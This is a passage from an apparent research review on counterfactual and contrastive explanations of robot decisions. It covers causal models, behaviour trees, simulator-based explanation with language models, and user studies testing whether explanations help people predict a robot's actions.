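Confidence is how certain the camera software is that it has detected the person's pose. Engagement depends on the person's distance and on whether the person and the robot are looking at each other. The robot greets the person with the highest score if that score is above a set minimum. Otherwise it gives a general greeting.

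A causal model records these relationships, with arrows from distance and gaze to engagement, and from engagement and confidence to the decision. To explain a decision, the program sets one variable to a new value (an intervention), recalculates everything that depends on it, and checks whether the decision changes. It repeats this for a range of values and looks for a threshold at which the decision changes. If the robot would greet person A at any distance under three metres but not further away, the explanation is that A was less than three metres away.

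Suppose A has a confidence of 0.9 and an engagement of 0.6, which gives a score of 0.54. Person B has a score of 0.40, and the minimum for a personal greeting is 0.30. The program lowers A's engagement in steps of 0.1:

| A's engagement | A's score | Decision with B present | Decision without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.54 | Greet A | Greet A |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | Greet A | Greet A |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | Greet B | Greet A |
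| 0.3 | 0.27 | Greet B | General greeting |

B's presence changes both the threshold and the alternative decision. The model therefore has to include everyone in view, and the program adds or removes part of the graph when someone enters or leaves view.

The program uses a template to turn each result into a sentence, for example that the robot greeted A because A was looking at it, and that it would otherwise have greeted B. The program was fast enough to explain the robot's decisions immediately in a field experiment with 92 passers-by.

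The question in this system is why the robot made its decision, with no foil specified. The program uses whatever decision it finds on the other side of the threshold as the foil. Someone who wondered why the robot didn't give a general greeting might therefore get an answer about person B. The program may also find several thresholds for one decision, and in the experiment it picked one at random.

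### Behaviour trees and events over time

Many robots run on a behaviour tree, a control program that checks conditions and runs actions in a set order. A signal called a tick starts at the top of the tree and passes through the nodes from left to right. Each node that runs returns success, failure or running. A sequence node runs its children in order until one returns failure or running, while a fallback node runs them until one returns success or running.

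The corridor robot could have a fallback node with three children:

1. If the way ahead is clear, keep the present speed.
2. If there is room to pass, steer round the obstacle.
3. Slow down.

The nurse makes the first check fail and the trolley makes the second fail, so the robot slows down.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) automatically converts a behaviour tree into a causal model. The model has variables for whether each node ran, the status it returned and, for action nodes, what it selected. The tree's structure determines the links between these variables. For example, the second child of a fallback node runs only if the first one failed. The developer specifies which facts about the world each leaf reads or changes, and how those facts affect one another.

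A question takes the form why(fact, foil). The program restores the recorded situation, changes one variable at a time and keeps every change that produces the foil. If no single change produces the foil, it tries pairs, then larger combinations up to a set limit.

Suppose the foil in the corridor is steering round the nurse. If the program removes the nurse, the first check succeeds and the robot keeps its speed without steering round anything, so the nurse's presence is not a reason. If the program moves the trolley out of the way, the second check succeeds and the robot steers round the nurse, so the lack of room is a reason. If the foil is instead keeping its speed, the nurse is a reason and the trolley is not.

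In the paper's example, a robot leads a memory exercise, and a caregiver asks why it ended the exercise instead of repeating the sequence. The answer is that the user's frustration was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below.

The caregiver can then ask why the frustration was 0.8 and not 0.7. The robot records every change in the situation and every result from the tree, so the program can go back to an earlier tick and run the same search there. By asking enough of these questions, the caregiver can trace a decision to something that happened much earlier.

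To test the method, Love and colleagues ran pairs of simulations that differed in one starting condition. When the robot's behaviour differed, they used the program to explain the first difference and checked whether the explanation included the condition they had changed. With randomly generated trees, behaviour differed in 706 of 1,800 comparisons, and the explanation included the changed condition in all 706. They also simulated the memory exercise, with a tree of 33 nodes and 26 facts about the task and the user. Behaviour differed in 196 of 200 comparisons, and the explanation again included the changed condition every time.

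These perfect scores show that the search works when its causal model is correct. In both tests, the model matched the rules of the simulated world, and the simulations gave the same result on every run. Real people and sensors are less predictable. If a developer leaves out a link between two facts, the program may miss every cause that acts through that link.

Finding the right reason is also only a partial success when the program lists it among many others. In the memory exercise, the program gave 8.5 alternative explanations on average and as many as 38. For simulated users with no memory, the average was about 18. The search also doesn't check whether a change is plausible. Marfil and colleagues mention that both the counterfactual situation and action must be physically possible, a condition that would help here.

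*Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026) identifies two remaining gaps. The explanations do not yet express uncertainty, for example that a user would probably have been happier with a different meal. The program also needs its questions in formal notation, and the paper proposes using a language model to translate spoken questions into it.

A robot usually has several parts, and a causal model may suit only some of them. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gave each part of a TIAGo home robot its own explanation program. A causal search explained how the robot asked people for help, a feature attribution explained its pizza recommendations, and language models explained its plans and navigation. To choose one program for each question, a selector first checked which part had failed.

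The researchers tested 20 situations, such as a blocked path or a person who refused to help, in three versions of the task with three questions each, for a total of 180 cases. The selector chose the right program in 179. The explanations named the true cause and contained no false statements in 93% of cases, compared with 66% for a single language model that received the same logs and data. The single model had particular trouble with the help-seeking skill, where the causal search did better. Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which system had produced them.

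### Questioning a simulator

A causal model requires someone to write down what affects what. A simulator can instead calculate the effects of a change, including how other people or vehicles react. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, present AXIS, a system in which a language model runs experiments in a driving simulator. The model has four commands:

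| Command | Effect in the simulator |
|---|---|
| add | Adds a vehicle with a given starting point and goal |
| remove | Takes a vehicle out from the start |
| whatif | Makes a vehicle carry out a different manoeuvre from a given time |
| what | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

Adding or removing a vehicle changes the situation, as in a counterfactual question. The "whatif" command changes the action, so it can show what would have happened under the foil.

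When a user asks about a vehicle, the language model receives a written record of the scene and chooses a command. The simulator runs the command and returns the new movements, along with measures such as safety and efficiency. The model then drafts an explanation and chooses another command. It stops when it has enough information or after ten rounds, then writes a final answer. It took about five rounds on average.

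In one scenario, a car cuts in front of another and brakes to turn right, and the second car moves into the left lane. When the model removes the first car, the second stays in its lane. When the model forces the second car to stay in its lane, safety and efficiency both fall. These results let the model explain that the second car changed lanes because the first would have slowed it down. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrongly attributed the lane change to the other car moving ahead and creating space.

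Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles each, and asked up to three questions per scenario. Five scenarios had normal driving, two had a driver who behaved irrationally and three had vehicles hidden from view. The evaluation used another language model, Claude 3.5, rather than human participants. The model compared each explanation with an expert's and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanations to predict the vehicle's goal and next action.

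The table gives the results without the simulator and then with it. The last two columns show the share of correct predictions.

| Language model | Correctness | Goal | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
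| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

Correctness rose for all five models. With no explanation, Claude 3.5 correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions, so explanations written without the simulator helped little or not at all in predicting goals. Explanations written with the simulator usually helped in predicting goals, but had mixed effects on predictions of the next action.

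The gains are probably smaller than they appear. The AXIS paper reports the explanation from whichever round scored best on correctness and user preference, while the model without the simulator had only one attempt. A real user wouldn't have those scores to choose by. The standard errors for the predictions are also around 0.1, about as large as many of the differences.

AXIS did worst when drivers were irrational or hidden. The models seemed to treat every driver as following the rules of the road, so they never tested what would happen if one broke them. In one scenario, a car stops because another car has stopped, which suggests that a third is approaching from behind a building. In scenarios like this, the models either missed the hidden vehicle or treated all the other vehicles as hidden. The five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better experiments.

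AXIS's explanations also depend on the accuracy of its simulator. If the simulated drivers react differently from real ones, an explanation may be true only of the simulation. The vehicles in these tests used planning algorithms, so the results don't show how well AXIS would explain a learned policy.

### Questions about safety stops

Some robots have a safety controller that can overrule their intended actions. A worker who sees the robot stop usually gets a warning light or a short message. *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the controller's records to answer questions. At each moment, the controller stores the situation, the action it allowed and any safety limits breached.

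The program handles three kinds of question. For "why did you stop?", it looks up the limit that caused the stop. For "why didn't you continue?", it checks which limit the robot would have breached by continuing. For "what if I step back?", it changes the worker's position in a copy of the situation and checks all the limits again. The certified limits never change, so a worker cannot make the robot act unsafely by talking to it.

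In the paper's example, a robot carries a steel beam across a building site when a forklift blocks its view. Its visibility confidence drops to 0.52, below the minimum of 0.6. A worker asks what would happen if they guided the robot past the forklift by hand. The program checks this case and offers to have the robot follow the worker, provided the worker stays within one metre of its right side.

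The example also shows how much the answers depend on the rules behind them. Elsewhere, the paper gives 1.5 metres as an example minimum distance from a worker. With that limit, the robot would stop if a worker came within one metre, unless the rule for guiding the robot took priority. The paper mentions an order of priority but does not give it, and a worker would need to know that order to trust the offer.

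Xu and colleagues built a simple rule-based prototype and have not yet tested it with users. It can show a worker which limit stopped the robot, but not why the minimum confidence is 0.6.

### Choosing the foil

The simplest way for a program to get the right foil is for the operator to state it, as Winikoff recommends. But Wachowiak and colleagues found that people often don't state the foil.

The program then has to guess the foil, and if it guesses wrong, it can leave out the reason the operator needed. In one of Winikoff's examples, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula when the first side is ready. The program assumed the foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, and answered that the robot had a spatula. It left out that the first side was ready, because this was equally a reason to throw the pancake. But someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake now, instead of waiting,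 needed to know that the first side was ready.

In another example, a rescue drone with a low battery had agreed to guide a rescue worker but flew towards a charging station. The program used charging the battery as the foil, and its output was that the drone was not yet at the station. A supervisor would more likely ask why the drone did not guide the rescue worker. The answer is the low battery, which the program left out. In both examples, participants in Winikoff's study preferred the full explanation.

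These mistakes happen because the filter removes every reason that the fact and the assumed foil share. One of those may be the reason that separates the fact from the operator's real foil.

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people guess an unstated foil. They begin with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks and not other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

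In their experiment, 200 people read 15 short scenarios, such as one in which Sally opens a window. One group chose what someone meant by asking why she did it. Each of the other groups made a different judgement about the alternatives, and the researchers compared these judgements with the first group's choices:

| Judgement about the alternatives | Correlation with the chosen foil |
|---|---|
| What could happen next, before knowing the outcome | 0.58 |
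| Which alternative is closest to what happened | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead, after knowing the outcome | 0.82 |

A program that picks the closest alternative is therefore using one of the weaker clues. A better guess would be the alternative the operator might have expected, given what the robot has now done. In one version of the scenario, the room also had air conditioning, which would have cooled it better than the window. Once people knew that Sally had acted, they were likely to ask why she hadn't turned on the air conditioning.

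Language models were less reliable at this task. Llama 3.1 70B chose the same foil as most people in 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2 did so in 10. Two small models did so in 6 and 5, about as many as expected from random guessing among the three options. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why something happened.

Guessing is probably harder for a robot than it was for the participants. The experiment gave them three options, and they assumed that the questioner knew the same facts as they did. A robot has to come up with the options itself, and an operator watching through a camera may not have seen the trolley. But a spoken question can contain clues that a written one lacks, such as which word the operator stresses.

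Winikoff's program can avoid guessing the foil by keeping every reason that applies to at least one valid foil. A foil is valid if the agent could have chosen it at the same point as the action being explained (the fact). More precisely, the fact and the foil must lie under different children of a goal that requires only one child, and each must be a possible first action under its child. For the coffee agent, going to the shop is a valid foil and all six factors apply to it, so the combined answer is as long as the full explanation.

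Combining answers can also add errors if some of them are wrong. When Love, Gebellí and colleagues ran all of the home robot's explanation programs and merged the results, 32% of the explanations contained a false statement, compared with 7% when the selector chose one program. In one case, the robot had not moved because it was charging, but the merged explanation also listed a nonexistent mistake in its plan as a cause.

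A program can instead name the foil in its answer. The drone's answer said that it had moved "instead of charging the battery", so a supervisor could see that the program had misunderstood the question. The pancake robot's answer did not indicate its foil. Marfil and colleagues describe plan explanation as a series of questions and answers. An operator who spots the wrong foil can correct it in the next question, but may not have time to do so while the robot is moving.

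### What each method needs

The methods differ in how much of the robot they need access to:

| Method | Access needed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-plan tree | The tree, the agent's beliefs and a record of its actions | Works only for agents with such a tree |
| Threshold search | The decision rule and a causal model of its inputs | The program picks the foil |
| Behaviour-tree search | The tree, its logs and a causal model of the surroundings | Assumes that the same situation always has the same result |
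| AXIS | A simulator that includes the behaviour of everyone in the scene | The language model has to choose the right experiments |
| Safety dialogue | The safety controller's limits and records | Explains only safety decisions |

An end-to-end neural policy, which turns sensor readings directly into movements, has no tree or rules to read. If a separate safety controller supervises the policy, that controller can still report why it stopped the robot. To help explain the policy's own decisions, a program can change the inputs, run the policy again and compare the outputs.

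*STACHE* (2025) explains a policy's decisions without access to its weights. It looks for the smallest change to the situation that makes the policy choose a different action. It also maps the range of similar situations in which the action stays the same, to show an operator how stable the decision is. But the smallest change may lead to an action the operator didn't ask about. For example, the robot might keep its speed when the operator asked about steering round the nurse. To answer that question, the program would have to search only for situations in which the robot steers round her.

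*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual methods for learned policies only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. There are far more ways to change a camera image than a grid, and most of them would not look like a real scene.

A program can also use a simulator to predict the consequences of a different action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that compare a policy's sequence of actions with an alternative sequence, including the one by van der Waa and colleagues. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses language models to let users describe the alternative in words. They can ask about a different action at one moment, a different style of behaviour, such as more cautious control, or a different controller. The answer compares what would happen in each case and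 can show that the alternative would have turned out worse, but that may not be why the policy didn't select it.

Someone with access to the weights can change the policy instead of the situation. *BXRL* (2026) describes a search for the smallest policy change that would make a behaviour more or less common. In its driving example, reducing a collision measure from 0.7 to 0.1 requires almost no change except slowing down more often when another vehicle is close ahead. The search is more useful to a developer fixing the policy than to an operator asking about one decision. It can also give different answers from different starting points, because several equally small changes may have the same effect.

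*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) studies policies that follow written instructions by changing only the instruction. It records a policy's inputs throughout one successful simulated task, then replays them with different instructions. The policy starts from the same random noise each time, so any difference in the planned movement comes from the instruction. The method also reads out the movement each layer of the network would produce, which requires access to the network's internals. The simulated robot never carries out the new movements, so the comparison cannot show whether it would have completed the task in the new instruction.

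None of these methods gives a neural policy goals or beliefs that could serve as reasons in an explanation. Winikoff suggests building a graph from a policy's observed behaviour and using it to attribute beliefs and intentions to the policy, as other researchers have done for ordinary why-questions. An operator could then ask why the robot slowed down rather than steering round the nurse, and get an answer in familiar terms. But the answer would come from a model of the policy, so it could be wrong wherever the two differ.

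## Whether explanations help people predict a robot's next action

A person can find an explanation clear and still misjudge what the robot will do next. Researchers check for this with a prediction test, in which people say what the robot will do in a new situation. If people who saw explanations answer more accurately than people who did not, the explanations probably taught them something about how the robot decides.

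In the corridor example, operators might watch the robot slow down behind the nurse and read the explanation that the trolley left too little room to pass. They would then see the same corridor without the trolley and predict whether the robot will slow down, stop or steer round the nurse. Someone who has understood the explanation should expect the robot to steer round her.

A prediction test measures understanding of a robot better than asking people whether they understand it, because people judge their own understanding badly. A supervisor who wrongly feels able to predict a robot may stand too close to it. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) measured felt understanding and prediction in 45 people who used a program that gave medical advice. People who felt they understood the program predicted its advice no better than people who felt they did not (correlation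 −0.007). In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people who had to identify a program's goal were often highly overconfident, and their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

Prediction tests also have weaknesses. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out that people can guess some actions without any explanation. A robot may also take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone who predicts one of them correctly may still have little idea of the overall plan. And a continuous output such as speed has no natural list of answer choices, so researchers have to pick a few values to offer.

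When a study tests whether people can predict a robot's action, the explanation must not reveal that action. Researchers can explain one decision and ask people to predict another, or they can explain the same decision they ask about but hide the action. Asking about another decision is closer to an operator's job, because operators learn from what the robot has already done.

### The field experiment with passers-by

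Love and colleagues ran a prediction test in a university entrance hall with the robot that explained its attempts to start conversations. The robot stood facing the door for eight hours a day over four days, with no researcher supervising it. In total, 115 passers-by took the test on its tablet. The researchers excluded 23 who had interacted with the robot more than once, which left 92.

Each participant saw a photograph of the moment the robot made its last decision, with a letter beside each person it had detected. A control group read only what the robot had done. A second group also read a reason-only explanation, which names the condition behind a decision, for example that the robot tried to talk to person A because A was looking at it. A third group read both a reason and a counterfactual statement, for example that the robot would have tried person B if A had not been looking.

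Everyone then imagined another person, Bob, standing in the scene, normally two metres from the robot and looking at it. They had to predict what the robot would do if one fact about Bob were different, such as whether he was looking at the robot. For people who had read a reason, this fact was of the same type as the one cited in the reason. Everyone could choose one of three decisions or "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1.

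| Group | People | Text beside the photograph | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 30 | What the robot did | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Reason only | 31 | What it did and why | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Reason and counterfactual statement | 31 | What it did, why, and what it would have done otherwise | 0.03 | 0.91 |

Random guessing among the three decisions would average −0.33, so even the control group did better than chance. Love and colleagues report that the reason-only group did better than both the control group and the group with counterfactual statements, and that both differences were statistically significant. The counterfactual group did not differ significantly from the control group, so adding a true counterfactual statement about the robot apparently removed the benefit of the explanation.

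The effect is small, however. Judging from the averages and standard deviations, about 14 of the 30 people in the control group answered correctly, compared with 16 of the 31 who read only a reason and 13 of the 31 who also read a counterfactual statement. If a few people had answered differently, the order of the groups would have changed.

These figures are also hard to reconcile with the reported significance. The reason-only group scored 0.17 higher on average than the control group, but the standard error of that difference (how much it would typically vary by chance) is about 0.23. The averages and standard deviations imply that the type of explanation accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores, but the paper's regression gives 7%. The experiment is weak evidence that counterfactual statements do harm, though it is a reason to test them further.

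Each participant answered only one question, so the experiment cannot distinguish people who understood the robot from people who guessed correctly, or show whether anyone would have improved after reading several explanations. The questions differed between participants because each came from a real moment in the hall. Participants tended to do worse when the photograph showed more than one person, but this trend was not statistically significant.

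The condition in the explanation may matter as much as its form. Questions about distance averaged a score of 0.37, while those about gaze, engagement and the camera software's confidence averaged between −0.03 and −0.05. Gaze was hard, especially for people who had read a counterfactual statement, although Love and colleagues had expected physical facts such as distance and gaze to be easier than the robot's internal scores. But the groups are very small when divided by condition, so these differences may be due to chance.

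Love and colleagues suggest that the counterfactual statements may have done harm by giving people too much to take in or by misleading them about the robot's intentions. In one example, the robot approached person A, and the counterfactual statement was that it would have approached person C if C had been very engaged. A reader could conclude that the robot wanted to talk to C and had settled for A.

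They did not measure confusion or mental effort, so they could not test either idea. They suggest in the abstract that counterfactual statements "may add some burden", but the experiment showed only that scores were lower. Another possibility is that people wrongly applied the outcome in the statement to the question about Bob.

### What the Bonn study tested

de Heuvel and colleagues studied feature attributions on a simulated robot that drives between obstacles, using the virtual-reality display that outlines important objects. They did not ask anyone to predict where the robot would go.

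Each of the 24 participants used four displays: no added information, outlines based on the attribution scores, the robot's lidar rays, and both outlines and rays. They saw 12 scenes with each display. In each scene, the robot drove for three seconds and stopped, and the display stayed on for another second. Participants then ranked five objects by their importance to the robot.

The researchers compared each ranking with the correct one using Kendall's τ:

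τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average was 0.52 with outlines and 0.42 without. Five objects form ten pairs, so, ignoring ties, people ordered about 7.6 pairs correctly with outlines and 7.1 without, which is about one extra pair in every two scenes.

De Heuvel and colleagues acknowledge that a benefit was to be expected, because the "correct" ranking came from the same attribution scores that set the width of the outlines.

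A display of random scores could pass the same test if researchers also took the correct ranking from those scores. The gain might be larger, because nobody could guess a random ranking without the outlines, whereas people could guess the real ranking quite well by assuming that objects near the robot or in its path mattered most.

After using each display, participants rated how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot. The table gives their average ratings over six questions, on a scale from 1 to 7.

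| Display | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Neither outlines nor rays | 4.6 |
| Outlines only | 5.5 |
| Lidar rays only | 5.5 |
| Outlines and rays | 5.6 |

The lidar rays raised the ratings as much as the outlines did, and adding outlines to the rays made almost no difference. The rays show what the robot can sense, but not how any of it influences the robot's speed, so people may feel better informed just because they can see more of what the robot is doing. Neither display had a significant effect on answers to a separate question about trust.

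De Heuvel and colleagues write in their abstract that the outlines improve users' "objective understanding", and they list better predictability of the robot among the paper's contributions. Their objective measure was agreement with the attribution scores, and their evidence on predictability was people's own opinion. They could have tested prediction directly with the same set-up, because the robot stopped after three seconds. They could have asked people where it would go next and then let it continue.

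### Saliency maps and reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict the actions of a game-playing program rather than a robot. The program, trained by reinforcement learning, controlled a tank and had to attack an object in one of four quadrants around it. It gained points for harming enemies and lost them for harming friends or suffering damage.

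The 124 participants were not computer science students and had never taken a course in AI. One group saw saliency maps, which highlighted the properties of objects that most affected the program's estimates. A second group saw reward bars, which charted how much of each type of reward the program expected from each possible attack, so people could compare the chosen attack with any alternative. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

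At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target and gave their reasons, then saw what the program did, along with the explanation for their group. They therefore had to base each prediction on what they had learned from earlier decisions.

No explanation gave a consistent advantage, and no group became more accurate over the 14 decisions. Much depended on the situation:

- At four decisions, at least 75% of people without explanations were right, so there was little room for improvement.
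- At two decisions, every group did no better than random guessing. The program had attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, which people found counterintuitive.
- At three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best.

Too much information may explain the results at those last three decisions. At one of them, a participant without explanations correctly expected the program to attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. Over the whole session, people with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

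Reward bars may have helped participants predict one decision, when the program attacked an enemy fort instead of a tank that was threatening a friend. About 77% of participants got this wrong. Of those who got it right, 68% had seen reward bars, although only about half of all participants had.

At the end, everyone described in writing how the program made its decisions. People who had seen both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither, but they did not get better at predicting the program's behaviour. A reader of the abstract might assume they did, because Anderson and colleagues report the better descriptions there as an improvement in people's "mental model score" and also write that a very good mental model lets a person predict a system's behaviour.

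### Partial credit for near misses

Counting each prediction as simply right or wrong could hide a benefit. Someone who expects the program's second choice has understood more than someone who expects its last. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, therefore score a prediction by how much worse the program itself considers it:

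loss = V(chosen action) − V(predicted action)

where V is the program's own estimate of an action's value. If the corridor robot gives slowing down a value of 5 and steering round the nurse a value of 1, an operator who wrongly predicts steering has a loss of 4. A second version of the measure uses the rank of each action instead of its value.

Koujalgi and colleagues applied both versions to the data from the tank game and still found no significant difference between the four groups, so the all-or-nothing scoring alone does not explain the lack of an effect.

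The researchers also tested 86 people on a larger version of noughts and crosses, with 36 squares and four in a row to win. Seven groups saw different combinations of three charts that showed the program's scores for the squares in different ways, and an eighth group saw no charts. Everyone predicted four moves, which 10, 3, 3 and 80 people got right, respectively. Because nearly everyone was wrong about the first three moves and right about the fourth, the charts had little chance to make a measurable difference.

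With partial credit, one result became significant. On the first move, people with one pair of charts chose squares that the program ranked, on average, about 15 places below its own choice, compared with about 11 for people with no charts and 7 for people with all three. Too much information cannot be the whole reason for that group's poor result, because people with all three charts did better.

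Partial credit can understate how serious a wrong prediction about a robot is. Passing a person on the left may have almost the same value as passing on the right, so an operator who predicts the wrong side would have a very small loss but could still be standing in the robot's way.

### Rules and examples

van der Waa and colleagues compared two kinds of contrastive explanation for advice on insulin doses. The participants did not have diabetes and imagined themselves as patients. A fictitious program, which followed fixed rules, advised a higher or a lower dose than usual.

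A rule-based explanation gave the decisive factor, such as the temperature, and the value at which the advice would change. An example-based explanation described two similar past situations, one where the same advice was correct and one where different advice was correct. A control group saw only the advice.

After 18 practice cases, the 45 participants predicted the advice in 30 new cases and picked the decisive factor in each from three options. People who had read rules were significantly better at picking the factor than either other group, but neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice.

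The people who had read rules also felt they understood the program better than the control group did. In the abstract, van der Waa and colleagues describe a small positive effect on "system understanding", which covers naming the factor but not predicting the advice. But each group had only about 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in prediction.

The researchers suggest that the cases may have been too intuitive, because people without explanations already picked the right factor almost 70% of the time. Participants also said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new cases, and some wanted to know why a rule existed. An operator who learns that a robot slows down when a gap is under 1.2 metres may similarly struggle to predict what it will do when the gap is wider but a door is opening into it.

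In a second experiment, the program was right only two-thirds of the time. People who read either kind of explanation followed its advice more often than the control group did, but did not make significantly more correct decisions. An explanation can therefore make people more willing to follow a program's advice without helping them recognise its mistakes.

The rules resemble the entrance-hall explanations that combined a reason with a counterfactual statement. In prediction tests, people who received either kind did no better than their control group. But van der Waa and colleagues had no group that read only the reason, so their experiment cannot show whether the counterfactual part made a difference.

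### Prediction tests from 2026

In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of a robot's behaviour in conversations with a group of people. The robot decides whether to address one person or everyone, and whether to ask a question, make a statement, acknowledge a remark, follow up on it or answer.

The researchers compared two versions of the program that controls the robot. The flat version chooses from all the combinations at once, while the hierarchical version decides in steps, one of which is whether to start a topic or respond to one. They fitted a decision tree to imitate each version's choices and used the path through the tree as the explanation.

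Twenty people watched video clips of the robot online. Four clips stopped just before the robot spoke and showed an explanation with the robot's choices hidden. Participants had to predict whom the robot would address and what kind of remark it would make. For four other clips, they made the same predictions without an explanation.

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Nigro and colleagues think the task may have been too hard, because the robot could often have reasonably made any of several remarks. The test was also small, as each person saw only two clips with each kind of explanation. The clips with explanations were different from those without, and if they were harder, that could have hidden a benefit.

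Participants nevertheless preferred the hierarchical explanations when they saw both kinds side by side, choosing them in 45 of 80 comparisons and the flat ones in 23. This preference was statistically significant, but the overall differences in ratings were not. In the abstract, Nigro and colleagues write that people preferred the hierarchical explanations and rated them as more helpful, but they do not mention the prediction result.

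A larger experiment directly compared feature attributions with counterfactual explanations, although it used house prices instead of a robot. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, divided 236 people into four groups. The first group saw an importance score for each feature of a house. The second saw one example of feature changes that would alter the predicted price, the third saw ranges of such changes, and the fourth saw no explanation.

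Participants first estimated the true prices of houses while seeing the AI's prediction and any explanation their group received. The group that saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. In the next round, participants saw only the features of new houses and guessed what the AI would predict. The four groups did not differ significantly on this task.

In their abstract, Röber and colleagues write that their results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations" for understanding the model. Their evidence is that people estimated house prices better while they could see the AI's estimate. That may be because people relied on the estimate more. There was no benefit in the round that tested whether people could predict the AI, and Röber and colleagues report no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation.

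Explanations improved people's predictions in a test with language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a yes-or-no question, a model's answer and a related question. Participants predicted the model's answer to the related question, then predicted it again after seeing the model's explanation of its original answer. The instructions called the model a "robot", but the study involved no physical robot.

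The explanations made predictions more accurate, both for people and for two language models that did the same task. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one, which was more accurate to begin with.

The related questions may partly explain the benefit. In one example, the first question is whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second is whether it could outrun a sports car. If the model explains its first answer by comparing top speeds, the reader can make the same comparison for the second question. A robot's explanation often includes only one condition, so it is less useful when several things have changed.

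### Kind of explanation and amount of information

A fair comparison between two kinds of explanation would give people the same amount of information with each, but none of these prediction tests strictly does so.

| Comparison | Difference in information | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reason only or no explanation (Love and colleagues) | The reason is extra | Small gain reported |
| Reason with or without a counterfactual statement (Love and colleagues) | The statement is extra | Lower scores with the statement |
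| Saliency maps or reward bars (Anderson and colleagues) | Maps for five properties of objects, or bars for six types of reward | No consistent difference |
| Rules or examples (van der Waa and colleagues) | Both concern the same factor, but only the rule gives the exact threshold | No significant difference |
| Hierarchical or flat explanations (Nigro and colleagues) | The hierarchical one adds intermediate steps | No significant difference |
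| Importance scores or counterfactuals (Röber and colleagues) | A score for each feature, one changed example, or ranges of changes | No significant difference |

The comparison of rules and examples comes closest to testing a contrastive explanation against a feature attribution, since the rules and examples explain the same advice by the same factor. However, both are contrastive explanations.

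In most of these tests, the researchers or the program also chose the foil. The reward bars were an exception, because people could compare any two attacks. Nobody could ask why the robot had taken one action instead of the one they expected, and then use the answer to make a prediction. The tests therefore provide little evidence about contrastive explanations that answer an operator's own question.

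To find out why counterfactual statements lowered scores in the entrance hall, researchers could give another group a second reason of the same length instead. In the corridor, one group would read that the robot slowed down because the trolley left too little room, and that it would otherwise have steered round the nurse. The other would read the same reason, and that the nurse was standing still. If both groups did worse than people who read only about the trolley, the extra text would be the likely cause. If only the first group did worse, the cause would be the counterfactual statement itself.

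## Whether explanations help people work out a robot's goal or policy

An operator who can predict a robot's next action may still not know what goal the action serves. Suppose one delivery robot has learned to avoid collisions and another has learned to stay two metres away from people. Both slow down behind a nurse when a trolley blocks the way round her, and an operator could predict this every time without knowing which goal the robot had learned. If someone then moves the trolley and leaves a one-metre gap, the first robot drives past the nurse and the second waits.

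A robot's goal does not determine its every action, since the robot can often achieve the same goal by passing on the left or on the right. But an operator who knows the goal can apply it to situations that are new to both the operator and the robot.

### Identifying a program's goal

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect reward over a whole task, not just at the next step. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, therefore asked people to identify the goal behind a program's behaviour. They trained four programs to play Ms. Pacman, a game in which the player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. Eating an energy pill lets the player eat the ghosts for a short time. Each program had a different reward:

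| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

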